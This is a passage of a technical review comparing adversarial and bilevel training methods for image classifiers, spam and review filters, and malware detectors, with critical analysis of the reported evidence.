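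A related method, friendly adversarial training, avoids training on the most harmful perturbations. *Generalist++* (2025) lists it among methods that ease the trade-off by weakening the attack. Xu and colleagues tested a version combined with TRADES. Here too, standard accuracy rose, from 84.67% with TRADES alone to 86.58%, while protection against larger attacks fell. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose by 1.24 points at 2/255 but fell by 1.22 points at 8/255 and 3.20 points at 16/255.

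However, fixed budgets can also fail to protect hard images. Ding and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from 500 CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary. The distance was below 0.05 for 37.8% of the images after PGD training with a budget of 2.5, and for 20.4% after MMA training. This is good evidence that a large fixed budget leaves many training images almost unprotected. But an image's distance can rise above 0.05 without the image becoming robust at the usual Euclidean test budget, which is ten times larger. DyART is a better counterexample to the objection, because it improves on PGD training at every tested budget with almost no loss of standard accuracy. It does less well against TRADES, gaining 2.63 points of standard accuracy but losing 0.91 points of robust accuracy at 12/255 and 0.80 points at 16/255.

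Whether less protection is a fault depends on why an image is hard. Many of the images that received small budgets under Balaji and colleagues' method look ambiguous to a person, and a perturbation can turn some of them into plausible members of another class, so it makes little sense to insist on the original label. But their rule lowers the budget whenever PGD succeeds, which can also happen because the network hasn't yet learned to resist attacks on a clear image. A smaller budget then gives the network less practice on the perturbations that fool it. To separate these cases, researchers would need to compare fixed and flexible training image by image, and ask people whether the images that lost protection still clearly belong to their original class after the attack.

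## What if the attacker rewrites its data for its own purposes?

Spammers rewrite their own emails until a filter lets them through, and they leave everyone else's mail alone. Fraudsters and malware authors do the same with transactions and programs. A perturbation limit such as 8/255, applied to every input, describes these attacks poorly. If a filter records only whether each word occurs in an email, every feature is 0 or 1, so a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, doesn't correspond to any email. A spammer can replace half the words if the message still gets the reader to click. A malware author can append a large block of harmless data to a program without affecting what it does, but changing one byte of its code may stop it from running.

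*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) distinguishes problem-space attacks, which alter the program itself, from feature-space attacks, which alter only the numbers the detector computes from the program. A feature-space attack may result in numbers that no working program would produce.

### When the attacker has one best response

In the spam game of Brückner and Scheffer, a higher score means that an email looks more like spam. The sender replaces each email's features $x$ with the $\hat x$ that minimises

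$$\ell_s(\theta^\top\hat x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\hat x-x\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the sender's loss from a high score, and the second is the cost of rewriting. Three conditions guarantee a unique best response: the loss $\ell_s$ is convex and smooth, the cost is quadratic, and every point in feature space corresponds to some email. The response is then

$$\hat x = x-\frac{\ell_s'(\theta^\top\hat x)}{\rho}\,\theta,$$

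so every email moves straight against the weights. With a linear loss, $\ell_s'=1$ and the score falls by $\|\theta\|_2^2/\rho$. The one-weight classifier whose attacker pays $2\delta^2$ is this game with $\rho=4$, which is why its perturbation was $-w/4$.

Brückner and Scheffer add the response equation as a constraint and use a standard solver to find the weights and one shift per email together, so the solution takes the attacker's response into account. However, no real filter can strictly meet the last condition, because there are only countably many possible emails but uncountably many points in feature space. The simulated sender can therefore choose features that no email has.

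Experiments on the game used four email collections, with 200 spam and 200 ordinary emails for training and each collection's later emails divided into 20 test sets. The version with a logistic loss for the sender did significantly better than logistic regression on 57 test sets and worse on 5. It did better than a zero-sum version of the game on 48 and worse on 9. It gained little on a collection that covered only a few months.

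The simulated sender also left ordinary email mostly unchanged, although the penalty for rewriting it was no higher than for spam. At the lowest penalty in the final experiment, the sender added 14.6 words to the average spam email and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for ordinary email. Ordinary emails already have low scores, so the sender gains little by rewriting them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic learners

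In their 2024 model, Benfield and colleagues drop the conditions for a unique response. The learner fits its weights to ordinary examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and to items $\tilde x_j(a)$ that the attacker controls through its choice $a$. With label 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, the learner's objective is

$$F(\theta,a)=\sum_i\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\sum_j\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\tilde x_j(a),\tilde y_j),$$

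and the attacker minimises the same loss on its own items with the labels reversed:

$$f(\theta,a)=\sum_j\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\tilde x_j(a),1-\tilde y_j).$$

Reversing the labels is different from maximising the learner's loss. For a spam email with score $s$, the learner's logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ and the attacker's is $\log(1+e^{s})$. The attacker's loss is steep for spam that the filter catches confidently and almost flat for spam that already gets through, so an attacker minimising it puts most effort into the spam being caught. An attacker who maximised the learner's loss would instead put most effort into spam that had already passed.

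Let $S(\theta)$ be the set of attacks that minimise $f$. An optimistic learner assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the learner's favour, and a pessimistic learner assumes the opposite:

$$\text{optimistic: }\min_\theta\min_{a\in S(\theta)}F(\theta,a),\qquad \text{pessimistic: }\min_\theta\max_{a\in S(\theta)}F(\theta,a).$$

For example, suppose one attack gives two spam emails scores of 0 and 0, and another gives them 1 and −2.58. Both attacks give the attacker a total loss of 1.386, but the learner's loss is 1.386 under the first and 2.966 under the second. The optimistic learner plans for the first attack, and the pessimistic learner plans for the second. Benfield and colleagues choose the pessimistic form because a spammer has no reason to help the filter. The two forms are the same when the attacker has only one best response.

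It is less clear that pessimism matters in their own model. They prove that ties exist by showing that two settings of the attacker's parameters can generate the same email. The learner's loss is then the same whichever setting the attacker picks. Brückner and Scheffer had already allowed for ties of this kind, between emails with the same features.

### Solving for the weights and the attack together

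The attacker in the 2024 model generates new emails. For each word, it controls a steepness $\alpha$ and a threshold $\beta$, and the value of that word in a generated email is

$$\frac{\tanh(\alpha(z-\beta))+1}{2},$$

where $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that stays fixed during training. With a large $\alpha$, the value is almost exactly 0 or 1, and $\beta=0.9$ puts the word in about a tenth of the emails. This makes the choice of words differentiable.

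Benfield and colleagues then replace the bilevel problem with a system of equations:

$$\nabla_\theta F=0,\qquad \nabla_a F-\zeta^2\,\nabla_a f=0,\qquad \nabla_a f=0.$$

Under the first condition, no small change in the weights lowers the learner's loss on the current data. The last is the same condition for the attacker. The middle one comes from the pessimistic choice among tied attacks, with $\zeta^2$ as a nonnegative multiplier. With $q$ words, the unknowns are $q$ weights, $2q$ attacker parameters and $\zeta$. A filter with 1,000 words has 3,001 unknowns and 5,000 equations. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard way to solve nonlinear least-squares problems, adjusts all the unknowns at once to reduce the sum of squared errors in the equations. This is joint learning, because one calculation produces both the weights and the attacker's data.

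However, the last equation sets $\nabla_a f$ to zero, so the middle one reduces to $\nabla_a F=0$, which need not hold at the correct solution. For the one-weight classifier with attack cost $2\delta^2$, the correct weight is 2. The first equation requires $\delta=-1$ and the last then requires $w=4$, but the learner's loss has a slope of −2 in $\delta$ at that point, so the system has no solution.

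The theorem behind the equations rules out this example by assuming that the attacker's loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from its best attacks. But near an unconstrained minimum, a smooth loss rises only with the square of that distance, so the assumption can hold only where the loss is flat around the solution.

Benfield and colleagues report that the solver always reached its tolerance, but the resulting filter depended heavily on the starting value of $\beta$. The generator may explain both results. They start $\alpha$ at 1,000. At that value, a random number just 0.02 away from $\beta$ gives a word value whose derivative with respect to $\beta$ is below $10^{-14}$, so the attacker's equation can be almost satisfied wherever the search starts, even if the attack is poor. The most reliable starting point they found was a $\beta$ that reproduced the word frequencies of real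 training emails.

### Performance on later emails and reviews

The experiments used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. Training used the oldest 2,000 items in each dataset, and testing used each later year separately. The number of items the attacker generated was 5% to 25% of the number of spam emails or fake reviews in the training data. The performance measure, $P_4$, is high only if a classifier does well on both classes.

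The bilevel filter was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression on emails up to 2001 and better on later ones. On reviews, it was no better in 2004 and 2005 but consistently better afterwards. Of these data, the early years are closest to ordinary test data, so the filter seems to trade some accuracy on familiar data for better accuracy later.

The comparison with Brückner and Scheffer's method is less decisive. On emails, the new model did better in every year from 2003 with at least one amount of attacker data. On reviews, the older method did better from 2004 to 2006, and the new model matched or beat it from 2007 with at least one amount. But someone running a real filter couldn't know in advance which of the seven amounts would work best each year. The evidence is stronger for reviews from 2012 to 2014, when the new model did better with all seven.

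Better accuracy on later data also doesn't prove that a filter resists attackers, because products, topics and vocabulary change even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) treats such drift and deliberate evasion as separate problems. A test in which spammers respond to the finished filter would distinguish the two better than splitting the data by year.

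### Limiting what the attacker can rewrite

An unrestricted attacker can produce spam that contains every word the filter associates with legitimate mail and none that it associates with spam. Such an email no longer advertises anything, but it keeps its spam label during training, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. This helps explain why the largest amounts of attacker data usually gave the worst results in the 2024 experiments.

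*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) starts from real messages and limits how much the attacker can change each one. BERT, a language model, turns each text into a vector of 512 numbers. The attacker can edit the vector, but the edited vector's cosine similarity to the original must stay above a threshold. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, so thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 allow angles of up to about 26, 8 and 2.6 degrees.

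In one example, Benfield and colleagues rephrase a phishing email as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." The rephrased email's vector has a similarity of 0.992 to the original's, compared with 0.735 for a string of random letters. An unrestricted attacker would prefer the random letters because they give a lower loss, 0.443 compared with 0.869, but a similarity threshold of 0.9 rules them out. At a loss of 0.869, the filter still gives the rephrased email a 58% probability of being spam, although Benfield and colleagues say that it evades detection.

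The constraint doesn't limit the vector's length, because cosine similarity ignores it. If a permitted vector has a negative score before any constant term is added, multiplying the vector by ten lowers the score further and leaves the similarity unchanged. The attacker can keep lowering the score this way, so no best attack exists. A limit on the vector's length would fix this.

With such a limit, the model would be a min-max problem. When there are two classes and each item has its own constraint, the attacker lowers every spam score as far as possible under either loss. Attacks that are equally good for the attacker then cause the classifier the same loss, so pessimism again makes no difference, and training needs no implicit term. The follow-up's main change is to the budget, which now follows the meaning of a text more closely than a limit on individual features would.

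The experiments used the same kinds of emails and reviews, but no reviews after 2012, and they used between one and ten attacker items. With the best setting for each year, the constrained filter beat ordinary logistic regression on every test set. It also usually beat Brückner and Scheffer's method, though not on emails from 2006. Its improvement over the unrestricted model was smaller, but the constrained filter's results varied much less across 100 random starting points.

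The gains over ordinary training are modest. Benfield and colleagues measured the distance between the median $P_4$ scores and those of the ordinary classifier across all test years. This distance was at most 0.0214 for every number of attacker items and every threshold they compared, so the median score in any single year changed by no more than about two percentage points. The loosest threshold, 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median.

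*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) applies the same idea to predicting numbers, such as a house price when the seller lies about the distance to the nearest station. In tests on data for 4,898 wines and 414 houses, prediction error was lowest with one attacker item for wine and two for houses. With many more, it rose to about the level of ordinary linear regression. A single attacker item can have a large effect because the objective averages the ordinary and attacker losses separately, which gives that item as much weight as all the ordinary data together. The simulated test attacks target a set of initial weights instead of the finished model, so they are weaker than attacks by someone who can probe that model.

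### Repeated retraining against malware

*Whetstones* (2026) points out that research on adaptive malware has mostly tested it against one fixed detector. Such tests can't show what happens when the detector changes in response. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) let both the malware and the detector adapt. They write the defence as a bilevel problem in which the attacker may make only changes that preserve what the program does, such as adding harmless content, renaming sections or clearing certificate fields.

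The detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so there is no weight gradient to compute. Instead, the defence alternates between attack and retraining:

1. Train the detector on the original files.
2. Attack it with MAB-malware, which learns by trial and error which changes evade detection and then removes the unnecessary ones.
3. Add the successful files to the training data, labelled as malware, and retrain on everything collected so far.
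4. Attack the new detector, and repeat until the attack finds few or no new evasions.

Each retraining treats the collected files as fixed, so it doesn't anticipate the next attack. The attacker's response enters only through the next round. For three malware families, these shares of malicious test files evaded detection:

| Malware family | Ordinary training | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
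|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round was nearly enough for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat, where the attack produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds before it stopped working. For Strab, the attack produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and finally 1 new evasive file in successive rounds. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any family, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

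This is good evidence that one round of adversarial retraining can be too little, but weak evidence of the "near-total immunity" that Jurečková and colleagues report. They used 500 samples per family, half of them malicious. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files, and the 1.89% for Strab is one file in 53. Even with no evasions among 50 files, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The increase in queries needed to evade the Strab detector, from 31 to 3,118, would also be based on a single file. The final test used the same attack as training, MAB-malware, so another attack might evade the detector with changes that MAB-malware doesn't make.

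### Could these methods reach deep networks?

The largest problems that researchers have solved exactly have linear predictors and a unique attacker response. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, the attacker wants a prediction of $z$ and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance it moves the features. If the original prediction is $s$, the prediction after the attack is

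$$\frac{s+\kappa z}{1+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{\gamma}.$$

Larger weights move the prediction closer to the attacker's target. A change of variables turns the game into a least-squares problem on a sphere, which the algorithm solves to the global optimum. With 30,000 features and very sparse data, this took between 0.7 and 9 seconds on a laptop, depending on the number of examples. The formula requires a linear predictor, and extending it to nonlinear predictors remains future work.

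The joint system that Benfield and colleagues solve for their text model with restricted attacks has at most about 5,650 unknowns, which include 512 weights, ten attacker items and their multipliers. A standard Levenberg–Marquardt step solves a linear system with a row and a column for every unknown. For a PreActResNet-18 with 11 million weights, that matrix would take about 500 terabytes in single precision, even without the attacker's data. Iterative solvers can avoid storing the matrix, but they would still need second derivatives through the network, and ReLU units violate the method's smoothness assumption.

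The text experiments use a deep network, BERT, but keep it fixed and train only the linear classifier on top. The attacker edits BERT's output, so the edited vector may not correspond to any text. Retraining in rounds is easier to extend, since it needs only an attack that produces working files and a model that can learn from them. Jurečková and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, where the main obstacle would be running thousands of queries per file and retraining a large network after every round.

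## What robustness-accuracy trade-offs result, and how do they compare with strong PGD training?

Image classifiers allow stricter comparisons than spam filters or malware detectors, because researchers can test them on the same images with the same budgets and attacks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives a mid-sized network a standard accuracy of about 95% and almost no robustness. PGD training with a budget of 8/255 raises robust accuracy to about 50% but lowers standard accuracy to between 80% and 86%. To improve on PGD training, a bilevel method has to raise one of these accuracies without lowering the other, or reach the same accuracies with less computation.

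### Why the two accuracies conflict

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first equals the label, +1 or −1, in 90% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. The second is always 0.1 times the label. A classifier that uses only the second number is 100% accurate on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 0.25 can always flip that number's sign, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses only the first number is 90% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.25 is too small to flip the first number's sign.

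No classifier can achieve both the 100% and the 90%. The inputs $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ belong to different classes but are only 0.2 apart, so a classifier that defends one of them against every perturbation in the budget must mislabel the other. If they were 0.3 apart, a classifier could label both correctly and defend one, and if they were more than 0.5 apart, it could defend both.

It is unclear how often real classes come this close, because the evidence from Balaji and colleagues consists of altered photographs.

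A shortage of training images can cause a similar conflict even when the classes are far apart. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label fixed throughout a box around each image. Cheng and colleagues found that a network can do this for its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. In practice, extra images raise both clean and robust accuracy, as we would expect if scarce data are part of the cause.

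### Setting the balance with TRADES

PGD training has no setting for the balance except the budget. TRADES, a method from 2019, adds one. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. TRADES minimises the average of

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(p_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the network's output within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary training. With a very large $\beta$, the network that minimises the loss gives every image nearly the same probabilities, so it is robust but useless as a classifier.

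In the two-number example, we can replace the cross-entropy with the share of wrong answers and the divergence with the share of answers that an attacker can change. The objective is $\beta$ for the classifier that uses the second number and 0.1 for the robust classifier, which uses the first, so minimizing it favours the robust classifier whenever $\beta > 0.1$.

TRADES changes the loss but keeps the min-max structure. Its first term, the loss on clean inputs, doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the attacker maximises the same total loss that the defender minimises. The implicit term in the defender's gradient therefore vanishes when the attack is exact.

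At common settings, TRADES and PGD training perform similarly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has 82.42% standard accuracy and 49.30% accuracy under AutoAttack after PGD training, and 82.41% and 49.63% after TRADES. The paper's own method, ARoW, puts a stronger penalty on the less robust examples and reaches 82.53% and 51.33%. Weighting the examples differently therefore raised AutoAttack accuracy by about two points over PGD training, without lowering standard accuracy or using a bilevel solver.

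### Bilevel methods beside PGD training

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for three bilevel methods. FAST-BAT differentiates a simplified attack, LeGo-BiO estimates the attacker's response from returned perturbations, and DS-BLO smooths the response with noise. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparisons at 8/255 and 16/255 on PreActResNet-18, and Qiu and colleagues ran the two comparisons at 10/255. The ResNet-18 results come from *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, whose experiments section reports robust accuracy without naming the attack. Each row uses the same perturbation budget for training and testing, and PGD-50 means 50 steps with ten restarts. Only rows with the same network and budget are comparable.

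| Network | Budget | Training | Standard | Robust | Test attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | FAST-AT | 82.39% | 45.49% | PGD-50 | 41.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | Two-step PGD | 81.97% | 44.62% | PGD-50 | 41.73% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | FAST-BAT | 79.97% | 48.83% | PGD-50 | 45.19% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 50.63% | PGD-50 | 47.05% |
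| PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | FAST-AT | 44.15% | 21.83% | PGD-50 | 12.49% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | Two-step PGD | 68.04% | 24.30% | PGD-50 | 15.40% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | FAST-BAT | 68.16% | 27.69% | PGD-50 | 18.79% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 16/255 | Seven-step PGD | 61.55% | 31.11% | PGD-50 | 22.99% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 10/255 | FAST-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% | PGD-50 | not given |
| PreActResNet-18 | 10/255 | LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% | PGD-50 | not given |
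| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | PGD | 80.83% | 50.63% | not named | not given |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | TRADES | 80.88% | 51.34% | not named | not given |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | DS-BLO | 81.11% | 51.79% | not named | not given |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | PGD | 70.19% | 32.31% | not named | not given |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | TRADES | 70.25% | 33.39% | not named | not given |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | DS-BLO | 70.32% | 33.99% | not named | not given |

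At a perturbation limit of 8/255, seven-step PGD training is more accurate than FAST-BAT on every measure, by 1.46 points on unaltered images, 1.80 under PGD attack and 1.86 under AutoAttack. At 16/255, FAST-BAT is 6.61 points more accurate on unaltered images but 4.20 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

FAST-BAT's higher standard accuracy at 16/255 may come from weaker training perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues shortened its attack step to two fifths of the usual length, standard accuracy rose from 68.16% to 75.06% and accuracy under PGD attack fell from 27.69% to 21.42%. PGD training can also trade robustness for standard accuracy by using a smaller training budget. A fairer comparison would be a seven-step PGD run trained with a budget somewhat below 16/255 and tested at 16/255, but they don't report one.

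When FAST-BAT is trained at a budget of 16/255 and tested at 8/255, its AutoAttack accuracy is 43.64%, slightly below the 45.19% of the version trained at 8/255. Its standard accuracy is also 11.81 points lower. Training at 16/255 helps only against larger perturbations. At a test budget of 16/255, it gives 18.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 11.51% for the version trained at 8/255.

FAST-BAT's clearest advantage is speed. Twenty passes through the data took 20.5 minutes, compared with 121.5 minutes for seven-step PGD training. But much of this gap may come from differences in implementation. Seven-step PGD needs about eight forward and backward passes per update, four times as many as FAST-AT, yet it took almost 16 times as long as FAST-AT, which finished in 7.7 minutes. Zhang and colleagues kept each baseline's original settings, and FAST-AT's include mixed precision, which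 speeds up arithmetic by using numbers with fewer bits.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran both kinds of training in the same codebase. Multi-step PGD training took only 3.7 times as long as FAST-AT's method, single-step training with a random start. If seven-step PGD took four times as long as FAST-AT on Zhang and colleagues' hardware, it would need about 31 minutes, and FAST-BAT would save about a third of that time rather than five sixths.

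LeGo-BiO has 1.14 points more standard accuracy than FAST-BAT and 0.76 points less robust accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because Qiu and colleagues trained LeGo-BiO with a cyclic learning rate and FAST-BAT with a constant one, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used a cyclic rate for FAST-BAT. The experiment also lacks the most informative baseline, ordinary training on the same PGD perturbations that LeGo-BiO's attacker produces, which would isolate the effect of the estimated implicit term.

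DS-BLO is the only one of the three that beats multi-step PGD training on both measures. At 8/255, it leads PGD training by 0.28 points of standard accuracy and 1.16 points of robust accuracy, and TRADES by 0.23 and 0.45 points. The accuracies are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.12 and 0.24, so chance alone probably doesn't explain these leads. Tuning is a more likely explanation, because the paper reports DS-BLO at three noise levels and TRADES at a single setting, and the table above uses the noise level with the highest robust accuracy. At the lowest noise level, DS-BLO's robust accuracy is 50.86%, below that of TRADES.

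DS-BLO's lead over TRADES is also inconsistent at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the paper's table lists DS-BLO's robust accuracy as 33.99%, but its text gives the top of the range as 33.39%, the same figure as for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, DS-BLO leads TRADES by 0.34 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 but trails by 1.22 points at 16/255.

Differences this small should be tested with AutoAttack, because PGD can rank methods wrongly. In the 2022 comparison that includes ARoW, the method GAIR-AT has 64.89% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, more than 11 points above PGD training, but 41.35% under AutoAttack, almost eight points below PGD training.

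### Catastrophic overfitting

FAST-AT's standard accuracy of 44.15% at 16/255 is a symptom of catastrophic overfitting, a problem that mainly affects training with attacks that take very little compute. Partway through training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack it trains on. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* distinguishes this sudden collapse from robust overfitting, which is gradual.

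A single-step attack follows the slope of the loss at its starting point, which works well only if the loss is close to linear across the box. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the loss is 0.2 at the unaltered image, 3 halfway to the limit and 0.1 at the limit. The attack jumps straight to the limit and finds a loss of 0.1, so the classifier looks safe even though a perturbation half as large would fool it. In bilevel terms, the attack no longer solves the lower-level problem, and this failure is hidden from the upper-level problem, which uses only the loss at the returned perturbation.

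Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, it fell from 44% to 11% while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the single-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack no longer pointed toward a harmful perturbation. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, which hid the collapse completely.

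Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changes the training loss by at most 7.5% but removes about 70% to 77% of the robust accuracy. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops too far, and adds penalties that keep the network's scores on altered and unaltered images similar. This combination avoided the collapse in every run.

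The explanation is less complete than the measurements. Pan argues that the reset is safe because random drift largely cancels out in the average. But the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, where the reset fails. Pan attributes that failure to drift in a consistent direction, which means that something in plain FGSM training does push the weights towards collapse.

Other remedies make the single step more reliable. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), random starts prevent the collapse only up to a budget of about 8/255. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), penalises differences in direction between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. It prevents the collapse up to 16/255 but makes training three to four times slower. The 2020 paper also finds that stopping before the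 collapse leaves a suboptimal model.

FAST-BAT avoids the collapse without such a penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments without early stopping, FAST-AT lost robustness sharply at budgets above 8/255, but FAST-BAT did not. With early stopping at 16/255, FAST-AT's standard accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.27 points over ten runs, compared with 0.25 for FAST-BAT. FAST-BAT's gradients also stayed almost as well aligned as those of a network trained with GradAlign.

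A collapsed network can still classify unaltered images well, so robust accuracy is needed to detect the collapse. In the same experiments, ATTA, another fast method, had 67.37% standard accuracy at 16/255, close to FAST-BAT's, but 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

However, two-step PGD training also avoided catastrophic overfitting, and its standard accuracy at 16/255 was almost the same as FAST-BAT's. FAST-BAT also takes two gradient steps by default, one to choose the linearisation point and one from that point. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the first step with uniform random noise, FAST-BAT suffered catastrophic overfitting. Its accuracies at 16/255 were then 43.42% standard and 21.25% under PGD, nearly the same as FAST-AT's 44.15% and 21.83%. The implicit term therefore seems unable to prevent catastrophic overfitting without the extra attack step.

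### What does the implicit term contribute?

FAST-BAT is still more robust than two-step PGD training, which makes two-step PGD the most useful baseline for judging the implicit term. At 8/255, FAST-BAT gains 3.46 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and loses 2.00 points of standard accuracy. At 16/255, it gains 3.39 points under AutoAttack with no loss of standard accuracy. The pattern is similar on larger networks at 8/255. With a wide residual network, FAST-BAT reaches 49.93% accuracy under PGD attack and 81.66% standard accuracy, compared with 45.47% and 85.52% for two-step PGD training.

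Two differences between the methods could explain these gains. FAST-BAT's attack uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, and its weight update includes the implicit term. One could separate their effects by setting the implicit term's learning rate, $\alpha_2$, to zero and leaving the attack unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues report no such run.

They do report two sweeps at 16/255 that seem to address the question. One varies the length of the attack step, $1/\lambda$, and the other varies $\alpha_2$ as a fraction of the ordinary learning rate $\alpha_1$:

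| Setting of $\alpha_2$ | Standard | Robust, PGD-50 | Step length with the same robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.025\,\alpha_1$ | 75.06% | 21.42% | 1000/255 |
| $0.0167\,\alpha_1$ | 69.31% | 23.34% | 1500/255 |
| $0.0125\,\alpha_1$ | 68.16% | 27.69% | 2500/255 |
| $0.008\,\alpha_1$ | 57.92% | 20.53% | none |

Three of the four robust accuracies are identical to two decimal places in both sweeps, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. In the step-length sweep, Zhang and colleagues adjusted $\alpha_2$ to keep the coefficient of the implicit part, $\alpha_2/\lambda$, at $0.1\alpha_1$. The attack therefore differed considerably between the three shared runs while that coefficient stayed about the same, so the differences in accuracy are better evidence about step length than about the implicit term.

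If the fourth run, with $\alpha_2=0.008\alpha_1$, used the usual step length, then cutting $\alpha_2$ by about a third lowered standard accuracy by 10.24 points and robust accuracy by 7.16, which would be strong evidence that the implicit term matters. But the paper doesn't give the step length for this run, and such a large effect would be surprising for a term that makes up a small part of the update. The test of the Hessian-free formula also suggests that the term matters little, since changing how training computes it barely affected accuracy.

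The closest available independent tests do not settle the question. Pan and Yao re-implemented more than twenty fast training methods but did not include FAST-BAT. Qiu and colleagues did train it, but they kept the implicit term on, and one of them, Prashant Khanduri, is also an author of the original paper. The evidence so far supports FAST-BAT as a package of design choices but does not show how much its distinctive bilevel part contributes.

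### Stronger PGD training

The seven-step PGD baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is not the strongest available. They trained every method for 20 passes on 90% of the training images. Pan and Yao trained for 100 passes and smoothed the labels, so that the target for the true class is less than full certainty. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a ResNet-18, and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, a PreActResNet-18. They allowed no extra data and averaged the results over three runs. In the table, each pair gives standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack:

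| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 77.66% / 43.09% | 49.00% / 21.42% | 43.91% / 16.33% | 1,902 |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69% / 48.52% | 64.45% / 19.97% | 59.67% / 11.24% | 2,997 |
| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99% | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.35% / 44.33% | 59.11% / 21.44% | 51.37% / 17.04% | 6,954 |
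| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% | 7,027 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, it raises the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.16 points, lowers standard accuracy by 2.99 points, and adds only about 1% to training time. This robustness gain is larger than the gap between FAST-BAT and FAST-AT at 8/255, and more than five times DS-BLO's lead over PGD training. Any comparison between a bilevel solver and PGD depends heavily on whether the PGD baseline uses averaging.

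Fast methods without a bilevel solver also come close to this stronger baseline. LIET, which removes label information from the construction of its attack, trails PGD with averaging by half a point under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and takes 37% of the time. Pan's combination of penalties and weight resets reaches 50.45%, about the same as PGD. On CIFAR-100, its AutoAttack accuracy is 27.15%, slightly higher than PGD's, with roughly half the compute. FAST-BAT's 45.19% comes from a shorter training schedule and is not directly comparable, but FAST-BAT trailed the weaker PGD baseline in its own experiments by 1.86 points.

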